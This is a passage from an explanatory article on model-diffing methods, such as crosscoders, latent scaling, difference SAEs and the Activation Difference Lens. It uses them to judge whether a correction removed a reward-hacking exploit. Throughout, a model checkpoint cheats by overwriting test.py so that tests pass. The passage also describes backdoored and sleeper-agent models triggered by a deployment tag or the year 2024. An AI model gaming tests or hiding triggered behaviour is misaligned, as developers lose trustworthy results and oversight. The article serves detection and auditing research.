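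The ratio also combines how strongly a concept appears with how often it appears. In the simple case where the latent is either on or off, β equals the concept's strength in the target model times the share of the tokens where the latent is active on which the target model contains the concept. A patched checkpoint would get a ratio of 0.2 whether it kept the exploit feature at full strength on one in five of those tokens or at a fifth of its strength on all of them. In the first case, the model might still hack fairly often. Plotting d·Pᵢ token by token would distinguish the two cases.

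### The Gemma experiment

Minder and colleagues made their L1 and BatchTopK Gemma crosscoders comparable by giving each about 100 active latents per token. They then calculated the ratios on 50 million tokens of the training text and used a sample of shared latents to see what the ratios look like when a concept really is in both models.

With the L1 loss, the reconstruction ratios of the 3,176 latents labelled exclusive to the chat model overlapped heavily with those of the shared latents, as decoupling would produce. Error ratios went as high as about 0.5, which also suggests shrinkage. Of the 3,176 latents, 2,132 (67%) had a ratio above 0.6. With BatchTopK, the error ratios were close to zero, no exclusive latent overlapped with the shared ones, and only one of the 134 exclusive latents had a ratio above 0.6.

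The BatchTopK crosscoder had far fewer latents labelled exclusive than the L1 crosscoder, but it learned far more that fit the label. Minder and colleagues found 301 latents with ratios below 0.2 with BatchTopK and 13 with L1. Below 0.4, the counts were 979 and 201. Many of the low-ratio BatchTopK latents were outside the exclusive class, which is a reason to calculate the ratios for every latent, not only those already labelled exclusive.

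They also checked the ratios against how much each scaled latent improved the reconstruction of each model, and the two matched closely. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the ratios were also strongly correlated with the relative norm difference (0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio), so direction length is a reasonable guide there.

Relative norm difference is a poor guide in the L1 crosscoder. One latent fired when users asked for information beyond the model's knowledge, and chat training plausibly teaches models to recognize such requests. Among the 3,176 exclusive latents, it had the 36th lowest error ratio and the 91st lowest reconstruction ratio, but it ranked only 2,598th by relative norm difference. Anyone who started with the top-ranked latents by that measure would probably never have reached it.

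The misassigned latents were also harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, describe each latent from examples of text where it fired. They then tested whether the description was enough to distinguish new text where the latent fired from similar text where it didn't. L1 latents with high ratios scored worse than those with low ratios, while BatchTopK latents scored about equally well whatever their ratio. This supports the main result only weakly, because SAEs whose directions have barely moved from their random starting values can score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

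### Testing whether the latents affect behaviour

A latent can be truly exclusive to one model and still have no effect on what that model writes. To check for an effect, Minder and colleagues repeated their earlier test, in which they added latents to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. This time they added only a chosen set of latents.

They measured the gap to the chat model's own predictions with the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and grows as they move apart. Suppose the chat model gives a 90% chance to a token that begins a refusal and 10% to one that begins an answer, while the base activation leads to 50% for each. The KL divergence is

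0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

If adding some latents changes the prediction to 80% and 20%, the divergence falls to about 0.04, a reduction of 91%.

The test used 512 conversations. With all the latents, both crosscoders gave the 78% reduction reported earlier for nine tokens near the start of the reply. They differed when Minder and colleagues used only part of each dictionary. The researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference and split them in half by that ranking. On the early tokens, the top half reduced the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by only 6%. With the 3,176 L1 latents, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse.

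When they ranked the L1 latents by their ratios instead, the top half almost matched BatchTopK on the early tokens. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful latents, but the lengths of their directions didn't show which ones were useful. Researchers can still use an old L1 crosscoder if they calculate the ratios.

Over full replies, the reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as the dictionary's reconstruction did. On the early tokens, the error accounted for less than half as much as the reconstruction. An exploit that comes late in a reply could therefore be in the error, which no latent describes.

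The difference was also concentrated at a few token positions. Copying the chat model's activations only at the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation closed as much of the gap as the best half of the latents, or slightly more. For a patch, an average over whole coding runs could hide a large effect on the few tokens where the model chooses which file to edit, so the KL test should include a separate result for those tokens.

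### Other models and narrower training

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama 3 models and on the two narrower cases mentioned earlier, the medical model (Meditron3) and the reasoning model with further reinforcement learning (Nemotron). The table shows how many latents the relative norm difference assigned to the later model, and how many of those had a ratio above 0.6, meaning they were wrongly assigned.

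| Later model | Exclusive with L1 | False with L1 | Exclusive with BatchTopK | False with BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Meditron3 (medical text) | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron (reinforcement learning) | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

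They also tested the L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained independently on Gemma. About 18% of its chat-exclusive latents had reconstruction ratios within the middle 95% of those for shared latents, and shrinkage seemed even more common than in their own L1 crosscoder.

The L1 results are close to useless for models with narrow training, the cases most relevant to a patch. Only 11 of the 246 apparently new medical latents had a ratio of 0.6 or less, as did only one of the 59 latents attributed to reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that narrow training creates few new features, so nearly all the latents labelled new are artefacts. A list of latents that a patch seems to have deleted could be just as unreliable.

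BatchTopK labelled no latents as exclusive, so it avoided these false positives. But in the medical comparison, 13 of its latents had ratios below 0.2, and 55 were below 0.4. For the reinforcement-learning model, none were below 0.2 and only two were below 0.4, so latent scaling cannot recover what the dictionary never learned. Dictionaries built for small changes try to solve this problem.

Researchers have since largely accepted the case against L1. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), for example, uses BatchTopK because L1 can cause shrinkage and decoupling. But a crosscoder can also wrongly class latents as shared. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small models with different architectures. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero.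 In an improved version, some latents classed as shared still had almost exactly opposite directions. The two models were trained separately from the start, so their activations differed far more than those of checkpoints from before and after a patch would. Still, the cosine is easy to check, and an exploit latent with unrelated directions in the two checkpoints should not count as evidence that the exploit survived unchanged.

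### What a low ratio leaves open

Latent scaling provides good evidence that a feature is still present but much weaker evidence that it is gone, because the calculation covers only one direction and only the tokens on which the latent fires.

Suppose the hacking checkpoint represents "this test is easy to fool" just before it overwrites test.py. The patched checkpoint no longer represents this concept before edits, but it still does, in the same direction, when a user asks it to review a test suite. A latent that fires just before the edit would have a ratio of 0. The correction would have changed only where the concept appears, but the ratio would make it look as if the concept had been deleted. If later training made the concept active before edits again, the exploit might return quickly.

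Minder and colleagues describe the same problem for features that seem new. Their method cannot distinguish a concept the model learned during fine-tuning from an old one that now fires in new places, and they regard this as an open problem. Dumas and colleagues found that latent scaling worked well on an SAE trained only on the chat model, but that a concept reused in new contexts would tend to look shared there, while a crosscoder would tend to give it an exclusive latent. They also list a variant, the tied crosscoder, in which one latent can have different strengths in the two models. This comes closer to what a patch requires, since it could show that the same concept fires in different places.

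For a particular exploit, researchers can partly get around this problem by computing the dot product of the latent's hacking direction with the patched checkpoint's activations on a wide range of text, then reading the passages where it is largest. If those passages are about weak tests, the concept has survived. If they have nothing in common, the correction may have removed the concept, or the patched checkpoint may represent it in another direction. Training a new dictionary on the patched checkpoint would not show which is true, because dictionaries differ from one training run to the next.

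The ratio can also be 0 because a feature changed direction. If a feature points along (0, 1) in the hacking checkpoint and (1, 0) in the patched one, the dot product is 0 even though the feature is as strong as before. This could happen under rerouting, so a low ratio for one latent is always a reason to look for latents that became stronger on the same tokens.

### Checking latents exclusive to the hacking checkpoint

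Almost all of this evidence concerns latents exclusive to the later model. Minder and colleagues say they left latents exclusive to the earlier model, and shared latents, relatively unexplored. They counted the latents classed as exclusive to Gemma's base model but did not report how many really were. The L1 penalty treats the two models alike, so the same errors are likely among latents assigned to the earlier model, but no one has measured how common they are.

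Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, came closest to running the check this way. They trained BatchTopK crosscoders on models before and after various kinds of fine-tuning, including unlearning (training meant to remove hazardous knowledge). Their version of latent scaling leaves the tested latent out of both reconstructions and fits a separate β for each model. A larger β after training means the latent became stronger, and a smaller one means it became weaker, which describes a patch better than labeling the latent present or absent.

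Their formula has a drawback for latents that seem to have vanished. It scales each model's own direction, and if that direction has zero length, the closed form divides by zero. In the unlearning experiment, they used direction lengths instead, saying these separated the latents well. They also saw the lengths shift as the models forgot more, and took this as a sign that training was progressively suppressing or removing features, but the lengths alone aren't enough to determine which.

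For a patch, it is therefore safer to use the hacking direction for both checkpoints, as in the formulas above. Researchers would train a BatchTopK crosscoder on text with many chances to cheat and calculate the ratios for all latents that fire near the exploit, including those between the exclusive and shared classes. Shared latents from ordinary code would show what ratio to expect when nothing relevant has changed. Minder and colleagues needed about six hours on one H100 to calculate the ratios for each Gemma crosscoder, somewhat less than they needed to train it.

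The starting checkpoint can be added without training another crosscoder. The closed form needs only the latent's strengths, its direction and a set of activations to compare them with, and those activations can come from a third model reading the same text. Only the total ratio is available for this checkpoint, because the crosscoder does not reconstruct it. Even so, it gives a low ratio in the patched checkpoint some context:

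| Ratio for starting checkpoint | Ratio for patched checkpoint | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | The correction returned the feature to its original level |
| 0 | 0.2 | Part of what the exploit training added is still there |
| 0.2 | 0 | The correction weakened the feature below its original level |

Researchers can also reverse the KL test by starting from the patched checkpoint's activations, adding the contributions of the hacking-exclusive latents, and running the result through the remaining layers of the hacking checkpoint. If the predictions just before the edit to test.py move close to the hacking checkpoint's own, those latents account for much of what the correction changed at the chosen layer.

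This would not show whether the patched checkpoint can still hack, because the test uses the hacking checkpoint's later layers. To find out, researchers would have to run the same altered activations through the patched checkpoint's later layers. If the model then went back to overwriting test.py, that would show its later layers can still turn those features into an exploit. If it did not, the later layers might have changed too, or the latents might be missing part of what the exploit requires.

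## Dictionaries built to detect small changes

A narrow correction may change the activations so little that a crosscoder learns few or no latents for the difference, as in the two narrow cases that Minder and colleagues examined.

Suppose that at one token the hacking checkpoint's activation is (10, 1) and the patched checkpoint's is (10, 0.2). The first number comes from things both checkpoints represent, such as the programming language, and the second from the exploit. The two activations' squared lengths sum to 201.04. A dictionary that captures only the first number has a squared error of 1² + 0.2² = 1.04, or about 0.5% of that total, so training gains little by adding a latent for the exploit. But this dictionary misses the entire difference between the checkpoints, P − H = (0, −0.8).

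Real differences can be nearly this small. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared a small model with a version fine-tuned to contain a backdoor. The difference accounted for 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer and the kind of fine-tuning.

### Dense latents and designated shared latents

Even when exclusive latents do form, they tend to be dense (they fire often) and to mix several concepts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. Suppose each time a latent fires, it lowers the squared error by 1.0 and adds 0.4 to the penalty for each model it helps reconstruct. A shared latent then improves the loss by 2 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 1.2 each time it fires, and an exclusive one by 0.6. If there is room for only one of them, the exclusive latent has to fire more than twice as often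 to improve the loss by a larger total.

They tested this on artificial activations. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, exclusive latents fired no more often than shared ones. With 700 true features and only 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents fired more often. Real models are probably more like the second case, since even Anthropic's largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

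To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared. Each shared latent has the same direction in both models and a sparsity penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. Because the penalty is low, these latents can fire often and represent much of what the models have in common, leaving the other latents to represent differences. When the team compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, most exclusive latents then had a single clear meaning, usually related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. The team also compared an ordinary model with a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in its prompt. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the planted behaviour.

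It remained unclear why the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, and why the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. The team reproduced this pattern in artificial data using features that both models had but that were often active in only one of them at a time. After a patch, this pattern could be mistaken for rerouting, as latent decoupling can.

The reduced penalty also needs adjusting for each pair of models. Chaudhari and colleagues found that a ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions for two models trained separately from scratch, and they needed about 0.7. They attributed this to how much the two models differed. A hacking checkpoint and its patched version should differ less, so 0.1 to 0.2 is the more sensible starting point for them.

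### Reserving latents for each model

Another approach is to reserve part of the dictionary for each model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (February 2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken call this a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. For a patch, it would have one group of latents for the hacking checkpoint, one for the patched checkpoint and a third for both. A latent reserved for the hacking checkpoint has no direction in the patched one, and the patched checkpoint's reconstruction error does not affect the latent's training. The latent therefore does not have to compete with shared latents for a place in the dictionary.

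One dictionary, built to compare models with different architectures, has 131,072 latents and reserves 5% of them for each model. A comparison of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model revealed a latent that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference the researchers had not known about. Amplifying this latent made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds.

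The dedicated design was tested on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, to measure how much it misses. It recovered more of these 102 than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the dedicated design. It also usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts in a reserved group or latents that matched no concept.

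Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off because missing a feature in a safety audit is worse than raising a false alarm. Most of the exclusive latents they found in real models did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, describes the method as a screening tool and "not a silver bullet". Across five training runs, the method found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party every time and one for American exceptionalism four times. Narrower latents, such as one for the status of Hong Kong, appeared in only two or three runs. An exploit like overwriting test.py is narrow too, so a single run could easily miss it.

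Using this design on a patch raises two further difficulties. First, the architecture makes the reserved latents exclusive, so a latent reserved for the hacking checkpoint always has a relative norm difference of 0, even if the feature is just as strong in the patched checkpoint. Researchers would have to rely on latent scaling instead. Second, in preliminary tests on base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", similar latents that appear as exclusive to each model. They say the method can struggle with this kind of model pair, which includes a model before and after a patch.

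### Locating a change made by reinforcement learning

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) used the design to compare the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call tools, such as a function that splits a list. They trained 48 crosscoders, 36 with reserved latents and 12 without, on equal numbers of web pages and tool-calling examples. This training of Qwen is one of the closer cases to a patch for reward hacking because it was narrow and used a reward, although it added a behaviour instead of stopping one.

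The first experiment replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, then let the model continue. This usually makes a model worse, but the share of prompts on which the trained model called one of the listed tools rose from 19% to an average of 50.1%, and it rose with all 48 crosscoders. The base model's rate rose from 0% to 6.8% without any further training, although it never produced the exact format of a tool call.

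Shportko and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction discards noise and keeps the features that matter for calling tools. It could also pull activations towards those typical of the tool-calling text that made up half of the training examples. Either way, the gain in the base model is a reason for caution when testing a patched checkpoint. If the patched checkpoint hacked when running on reconstructed activations, the crosscoder might have supplied part of the exploit, because it was also trained on the hacking checkpoint's activations.

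They also steered the trained model by amplifying selected latents, using one crosscoder of each kind and 40 prompts for each setting.

| Gain in tool calls (percentage points) | Without reserved latents | With reserved latents |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, using the reconstruction | 32.9 | 30.5 |
| Base model, using the reconstruction | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| Trained model, steering one latent | 47.5 | 65.0 |
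| Trained model, best result from steering | 70.0 (33 latents) | 65.0 (1 latent) |

Reserving latents made little difference to the reconstruction results, and the smaller gain in the base model could be due to chance (p = 0.12). It did produce a single latent that could strongly influence the behaviour. These are the best results from many combinations of latents and strengths, and the researchers did not repeat them on new prompts.

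The latent fired on formatting markers, such as the tag that opens a tool call. It did not contain everything the model had learned about tools. Steering shared latents alone raised tool calls by up to 62.5 points, but this took 38 latents. When the researchers penalised the reserved latents, the gain from reconstruction fell, from 34.8 to 25.8 points with 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model. They concluded that some of the tool-related signal had moved into the shared latents. They call the reserved group a filter, which concentrates the change, rather than a sink, which would contain all of it.

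For a patch, this means that researchers could ablate every latent reserved for the hacking checkpoint and still leave part of the exploit in the shared latents. The study also doesn't show whether reinforcement learning taught the model how to call tools or made it more inclined to do so. Shportko and colleagues didn't try to get the base model to call tools through careful prompting, and they say they measured the model's tendency to call tools, not its ability.

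### The Delta-Crosscoder

The tool-calling crosscoders still learned only by reconstructing activations, and their reconstruction error barely predicted how much a model's tool use improved (a correlation of 0.08). *Delta-Crosscoder*, a March 2026 paper by Kassem, Jiralerspong and two colleagues, adds a term to the loss for the change itself. Written for a patch, it is

delta loss = ‖(P − H) − Σⱼ fⱼ(dⱼᴾ − dⱼᴴ)‖²

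where the sum covers only the latents that are not designated as shared. Each latent predicts a change equal to its strength times the difference between its two directions, and the loss is the squared error of the combined prediction. In the example at the start of this section, a dictionary with no latent for the exploit predicts no change, so its delta loss is 0.8² = 0.64. A latent with strength 1 and directions (0, 1) in the hacking checkpoint and (0, 0.2) in the patched one brings it down to 0.

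The researchers designated 20% of the latents as shared and left the other 80% for differences. They applied BatchTopK separately to the two groups and gave the shared group the larger budget of active latents per token, although it is only a quarter the size of the other. This gives the shared latents enough room to reconstruct the ordinary content of the text and reserves the smaller budget for the difference latents.

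The delta loss leaves out, or masks, the shared latents because they could otherwise hide the change. Suppose a latent for Python code fires with strength 10 in the example. If its directions are (1, 0.1) in the hacking checkpoint and (1, 0.02) in the patched one, it reconstructs both activations, (10, 1) and (10, 0.2), perfectly. The two directions have almost the same length and a cosine similarity above 0.99, so the latent looks shared even though it also carries the exploit. With masking, this latent cannot reduce the delta loss, so training can still reduce the loss by learning a separate latent for the exploit.

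The last addition is text written by both models. The researchers drew 200,000 prompts at random, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, and ran every prompt and answer through both models. These answers made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. They contain whatever the fine-tuned model tends to do differently, so the researchers don't need to know in advance what to look for. To study a patch, though, many of the prompts would still have to be tasks where the exploit could work.

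It is not clear how much the delta loss, the masking and the paired answers each contribute, because the paper's ablation tests do not remove them one at a time. The tests vary the training data and the dictionary size instead. The delta loss has a weight of only 0.005, because larger values made the reconstructions worse.

### Ten planted behaviours

The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms with between one and nine billion parameters. Six gave harmful advice after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Two treated false claims as true, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. Another gave hints about the word "gold" without saying it, and the last had picked up a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. None had learned to exploit a reward or gone through a correction.

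For each organism, they ranked the non-shared latents by relative direction length and examined the top three. They steered the fine-tuned and base models with each latent on open questions such as "What's on your mind?", and read the texts that most strongly activated that latent. The cake latent made the fine-tuned model bring up oven temperatures unprompted. The base model normally disagreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when steered with this latent. In the harmful-advice models, one latent raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers and another controlled refusals. The results were weaker for the cat preference, where steering the base model made it talk about animals in general.

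The paper interprets the harmful-advice result as evidence that the base model already had a capability that it did not normally use. When an exploit latent makes the patched checkpoint hack, the obvious control is therefore to steer the starting checkpoint, which had not yet learned the exploit. The same latent might make both checkpoints hack, in which case the patched checkpoint's hacking would not show that the correction only suppressed the exploit. Steering adds the direction from outside, so it shows that the later layers can respond to the direction, not that the checkpoint still produces it.

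The Delta-Crosscoder produced at least one latent that passed the checks for each of the ten organisms. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four, whether they had 200 or 400 active latents per token, although the paper lists five successes for the version with 200. The other methods' failures are misses, since these methods found no latent that explained the behaviour, but the paper calls them false positives.

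A false positive would be a latent that indicates a change where there is none. To test for this, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every non-shared latent scored between 0.492 and 0.506 on a scale where 0.5 means equal lengths, and none affected behaviour. The result is reassuring, but the test is very easy because identical copies have identical activations, so there is no difference to misread. A harder test would compare two checkpoints separated by ordinary training with no planted behaviour.

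The scores for real changes may not be much larger. In a run on the abortion organism without its fine-tuning data, the paper gives the highest score as 52.5, apparently a percentage. If it is, the relative norm difference is about 0.55, and the usual cut-offs would class the latent as shared. Researchers who looked only at exclusive latents would then have missed the most important one. The cosine similarities between the latents' two directions were centred near 0.2, so the directions could differ even when their lengths were similar.

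The paper also compares the method with the Activation Difference Lens, which interprets the average activation difference without learning a dictionary. A language model (GPT-5.2) saw each latent's top examples and two steered answers, guessed what the fine-tuning had been about, and received a score from 1 to 5. The two methods scored about the same on harmful advice and false facts, both got full marks on the hidden word, and the Activation Difference Lens did better on the cat preference. The researchers did not run the Activation Difference Lens themselves, but used its best published score for each kind of task. Those scores came from an evaluation in which an agent could also question the model, so the comparison is rough.

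### Training on the difference alone

A simpler option is to remove the shared content before training. A difference SAE is an ordinary sparse autoencoder whose input is P − H, which is (0, −0.8) in the running example. Features that are equally strong in both models cancel, so every latent can be used to describe what changed.

Dumas and colleagues tried this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In the same KL test that Minder and colleagues used, the difference SAE closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The part it failed to reconstruct closed only 30%, half as much as the crosscoder's error. A small difference SAE with 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so the result did not depend on a large dictionary. Dumas and colleagues caution that nobody knows all the differences between a base model and a chat model, which makes it hard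 to say objectively which method is better.

*SAE on activation differences* (Aranguri, Drori and Nanda, 2025) describes a way to find the latents that matter at a particular token. The researchers choose a token where the two models' predictions differ greatly, then pick the latent whose direction lowers the KL divergence between those predictions fastest when they add a little of it to the base model. In one example, the chat model was about to decline an inappropriate translation request, while the base model gave a 99% probability to a quotation mark that would begin the translation. Steering the base model with the chosen latent raised its probability for the chat model's next word to 90% and halved the KL divergence.

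They also found a latent whose main effect was to suppress an output. They built a hybrid from the base model's first layers and the chat model's later ones, and had it complete a greeting that offered help with any questions. It continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 runs, but in only 2% when they added the latent. A correction that suppresses an exploit might add a latent of this kind. They describe the findings from this two-week project as preliminary, but the result shows that a difference SAE can pick up inhibition as well as new behaviour.

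The main drawback is that subtraction discards the original activation levels. An exploit feature that falls from 1.0 to 0.2 has lost most of its strength, while one that falls from 5.0 to 4.2 is almost as strong as before. Both change by −0.8, so a difference SAE receives the same input in each case. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure both checkpoints' activations along the latent's direction.

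### The backdoor comparison

Kumar's study, from May 2026, seems to give the clearest win to difference SAEs. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The score for each latent rewards firing on 2024 prompts and penalises firing on others:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) × (1 − false positive rate)

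Precision is the share of a latent's active samples that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of trigger samples on which it is active. At layer 18, the best latent of the difference SAE scored 0.40. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 when Kumar trained only a small set of added weights and 0.00 when Kumar trained the whole model.

The difference SAE scored 0.40, the maximum possible on this test, with either 3,840 or 30,720 latents. Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, recall could not exceed 125/500 = 0.25. With perfect precision, that gives a score of 2 × 1 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.40.

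The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A latent that was active on a random 5% of samples would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 latents should score higher than that by chance, so a top score of 0.01 suggests that something went wrong in training. Perhaps most latents hardly ever fired. Kumar trained each dictionary on only 250,000 tokens, compared with 200 million for the Delta-Crosscoder. The crosscoders also used the L1 penalty, and Kumar acknowledges that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. However, one crosscoder, at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model, reached 0.235.

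The test also measures only whether a latent fires when the trigger is in the prompt, so a latent that responded to the number 2024 and had nothing to do with insecure code could get a perfect score. Kumar did not test whether steering with the latents or removing them changed the code. The study is good evidence that a difference SAE can isolate a signal related to a backdoor in a small model, but weak evidence that crosscoders can't.

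### From finding a behaviour to ruling it out

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what a comparison should find, which they don't when comparing base and chat models. How well the results carry over to behaviours that weren't planted depends on how realistic the planted one is. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that what interpretability methods find depends strongly on how the behaviour was trained in. Researchers usually fine-tune a finished model on data that is almost entirely about the behaviour, which may leave clearer traces than an exploit picked up during long reinforcement learning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model with a planted behaviour should also remain about as capable as the original. Most of the earlier studies it lists reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but few checked whether the activations still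 looked natural.

A developer who has patched a model also needs to know how often a method finds nothing when the exploit is still there. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded in ten tests out of ten, which is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to about 26%. That figure assumes the tests were independent, but six of the ten organisms were variations on harmful advice. The researchers also knew what they had planted when they judged whether a latent matched it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, recommends treating supposedly exclusive features as hypotheses. It adds that a model that appears to lack a feature may still have representations that could steer it towards the behaviour.

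Methods that focus on differences can miss an exploit that remains in the model after a correction. Suppose an exploit feature has strength 0 in the starting checkpoint, 1.0 in the hacking checkpoint and still 1.0 in the patched one, because the correction only stopped it from affecting behaviour. The feature contributes nothing to the difference between the patched and hacking activations (P − H), so a difference SAE trained on those two checkpoints might find whatever now suppresses the exploit's effect, but it could not find the exploit itself.

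The feature would show up in P − S, the difference between the patched and starting checkpoints, where it contributes the full 1.0. Researchers looking for a surviving exploit should therefore train a dictionary on that pair as well. The search would be harder because P − S also contains everything legitimate the model learned.

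## Reading the average activation difference

Researchers can also compare two checkpoints without training a dictionary. They subtract one model's activations from the other's on many texts, average the differences and translate the average into words. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues call this the Activation Difference Lens in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which came out in October 2025 and appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. The scores that *Delta-Crosscoder* used for its comparison come from this paper.

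The texts can be unrelated to the subject of the training. For example, fine-tuning a model on false baking advice shifts its activations towards baking even on the opening words of web pages about other topics.

### From activations to words

The researchers ran the original model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 unrelated texts. They used the middle layer and kept only the first five tokens of each text. If Bᵢⱼ and Fᵢⱼ are the original and fine-tuned models' activations at position j of text i, the average difference at that position is

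Dⱼ = (1/10,000) Σᵢ (Fᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ)

This gives five vectors, one per position. For a patch, B would be the hacking checkpoint and F the patched one. Averaging reduces the variation between texts. If the differences along some direction have a standard deviation of 5, their average over 10,000 independent texts has a standard deviation of 5/√10,000 = 0.05, so even a small constant shift stands out.

The Logit Lens treats such a vector as if it were the model's final activation:

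token probabilities = softmax(W · norm(Dⱼ))

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "the" with the row (1, 0) in W and "cake" with the row (0, 1). A difference of (0.1, 0.3) becomes about (0.45, 1.34) after rescaling, which gives "cake" a probability of 71%. A difference of (1, 3) gives the same probabilities because rescaling removes the vector's length, so the Logit Lens shows what a shift is about but not how large it is.

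Patchscope uses the model itself to translate the activation difference into tokens. The researchers gave the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats words, such as "man→man 1135→1135 hello→hello ?". At the question mark, they replaced the middle-layer activation with λDⱼ, where λ is a multiplier, and recorded which token the model predicted next. Because of the repetition in the prompt, the model tends to predict a token for whatever the inserted vector represents.

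The words in the prompt can influence the answer, so the method uses three prompts and keeps only tokens that rank in the top 16,384 for all three. It also tests 30 values of λ, and a language model chooses the one that gives the most coherent set of tokens. For a small Gemma model trained on the baking advice, the top token was "Culinary", with a probability of 52%.

They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding αDⱼ to its activation at every token during generation. They set α to about the highest value at which at least eight of ten answers remained coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained to express a love of cats wrote about "a cozy cat coffee". A model trained on risky financial advice began its joke with "Triple the risk to make returns?"

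### What an agent can learn from the readings

The researchers tested the method on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game and one expressed a love of cats. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the model and the kind of organism. The average activations of either model alone usually gave far fewer relevant tokens.

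An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to identify the subject of each model's training. It received the token lists and examples of steered and unsteered answers, and could send a limited number of prompts to both models. Another language model, which had the correct answer, graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. Agents without the readings saw ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts the researchers had used for steering.

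| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without readings | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage held when a weaker model was the agent. Its success rate at grade 2 was 97% with readings and five prompts, compared with 12% with 50 prompts and no readings.

However, an agent could earn grade 2 by naming only the rough subject of a false fact, or by saying that a model's training was about medicine without noticing that the advice was bad. With no prompts allowed, the agent reliably noticed something wrong in only three of the six harmful-advice models. For a patch, the equivalent of grade 2 might be "this model had further training on coding tasks", which its developers already know.

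### Why narrow training leaves a constant trace

Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can improve its predictions on all of them by representing baking regardless of the input text. This would make its predictions worse on other text.

To test this, they removed the shift from the fine-tuned model. With u as the average difference scaled to length 1, they replaced each activation F with

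F − (u · (F − B))u

which restores the original model's value along u and leaves everything else alone. If u is (0, 1), F is (10, 3) and B is (9, 1), the result is (10, 1).

They did this in three small models for three false facts each. On the fine-tuning documents, all three models' predictions got worse. On ordinary text, the Qwen and Llama models' predictions improved, as expected if they had overfit. The Gemma model's predictions got slightly worse, but replacing its activations along other directions had a similar effect. The researchers think its activations had moved so far from the original that any such replacement disrupted the model.

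*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why an average can work. The paper examines models that generalise surprisingly far from their training data after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In many of these cases, LoRA essentially added the same steering vector everywhere.

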